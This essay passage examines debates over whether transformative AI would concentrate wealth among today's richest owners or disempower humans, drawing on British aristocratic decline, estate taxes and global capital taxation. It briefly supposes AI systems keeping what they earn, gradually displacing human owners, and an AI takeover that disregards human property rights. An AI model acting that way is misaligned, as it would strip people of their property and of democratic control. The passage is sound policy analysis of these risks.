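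Technology was only part of the reason the British aristocracy declined. Cheap American grain reduced farm rents from the 1870s. In 1909 the House of Lords, where the aristocracy sat, rejected a budget that included new taxes on land, and in 1911 Parliament took away the Lords' power to block taxes. The top rate of estate duty, a tax on property left at death, rose from 8 percent in 1894 to 40 percent in 1919 and 80 percent in 1949. Landowners kept valid titles, but they lost much of their wealth under laws they could no longer stop.

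Trammell and Patel predict nearly the opposite of Millidge. They note that founders of new companies now prevent old fortunes from taking everything. If AI could do the founders' work, the people who owned the AI would own the new companies too, and old fortunes would keep growing. The disagreement depends largely on whether AI systems, or organisations that they control, could keep what they earned. If they could, human owners might gradually lose their share as the aristocrats did. Otherwise, every new factory would still have a human owner, but probably one of today's billionaires or their heirs.

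### Trammell and Patel's assumption

Until now, owners who accumulated more machines also needed more workers to run them, which raised wages and lowered the return on capital. Once machines can do all the work, this no longer happens. Trammell and Patel conclude that without heavy taxes nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest at the time of that change, or to their heirs. They say they are only exploring what this model of the economy implies, and some of their hopes for redistribution depend on democracy lasting.

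Mowshowitz agrees that the conclusion follows, but only under several assumptions that the essay leaves unstated. Humans would have to keep owning most capital and making sensible investments while AI systems far outthought them. Governments would also have to respect private property indefinitely, however large the fortunes became. He finds this last assumption especially strange in an essay that calls for a global tax on capital, since he considers a wealth tax the "nice" way of not respecting property.

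The inconsistency is real but smaller than he implies, because a tax under a general law can take most of a fortune without making the rest insecure. Britain taxed large estates at up to 80 percent while its courts went on protecting what the heirs kept.

Making the tax work and keeping it under voters' control would be harder. Trammell and Patel think governments would have to cooperate, because investors could move their money to whichever country taxed it least. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes. If capital earns 5 percent a year, that country will hold twice as much of his capital as the other within roughly a decade. If it earns 100 percent, this will take a year or less. The country that attracted the most capital might soon be too strong for the others to punish.

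Mowshowitz thinks the major powers could impose such a tax on Earth if they wanted to. He doubts that voters with no economic or military importance would still control those powers. People without capital would then depend on charity, even if the government called it redistribution.

Trammell and Patel want to redistribute capital as well as income so that power stays widely shared. This partly addresses a warning in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the state would have leverage over people who lived on government payments. Someone with shares in many companies would be harder to cut off than someone who depends on a monthly payment. But the shares would protect their holder only as long as the courts enforced shareholders' rights.

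Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax AI use before those governments lose their reasons to care about citizens. Acting early would help only if later governments kept the law. India, for example, kept its constitutional promise to the princes for only twenty-one years. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* assumes that humans will avoid an AI takeover. It concedes that if AI systems disregarded human property rights, "our own humble redistribution policies will become irrelevant".
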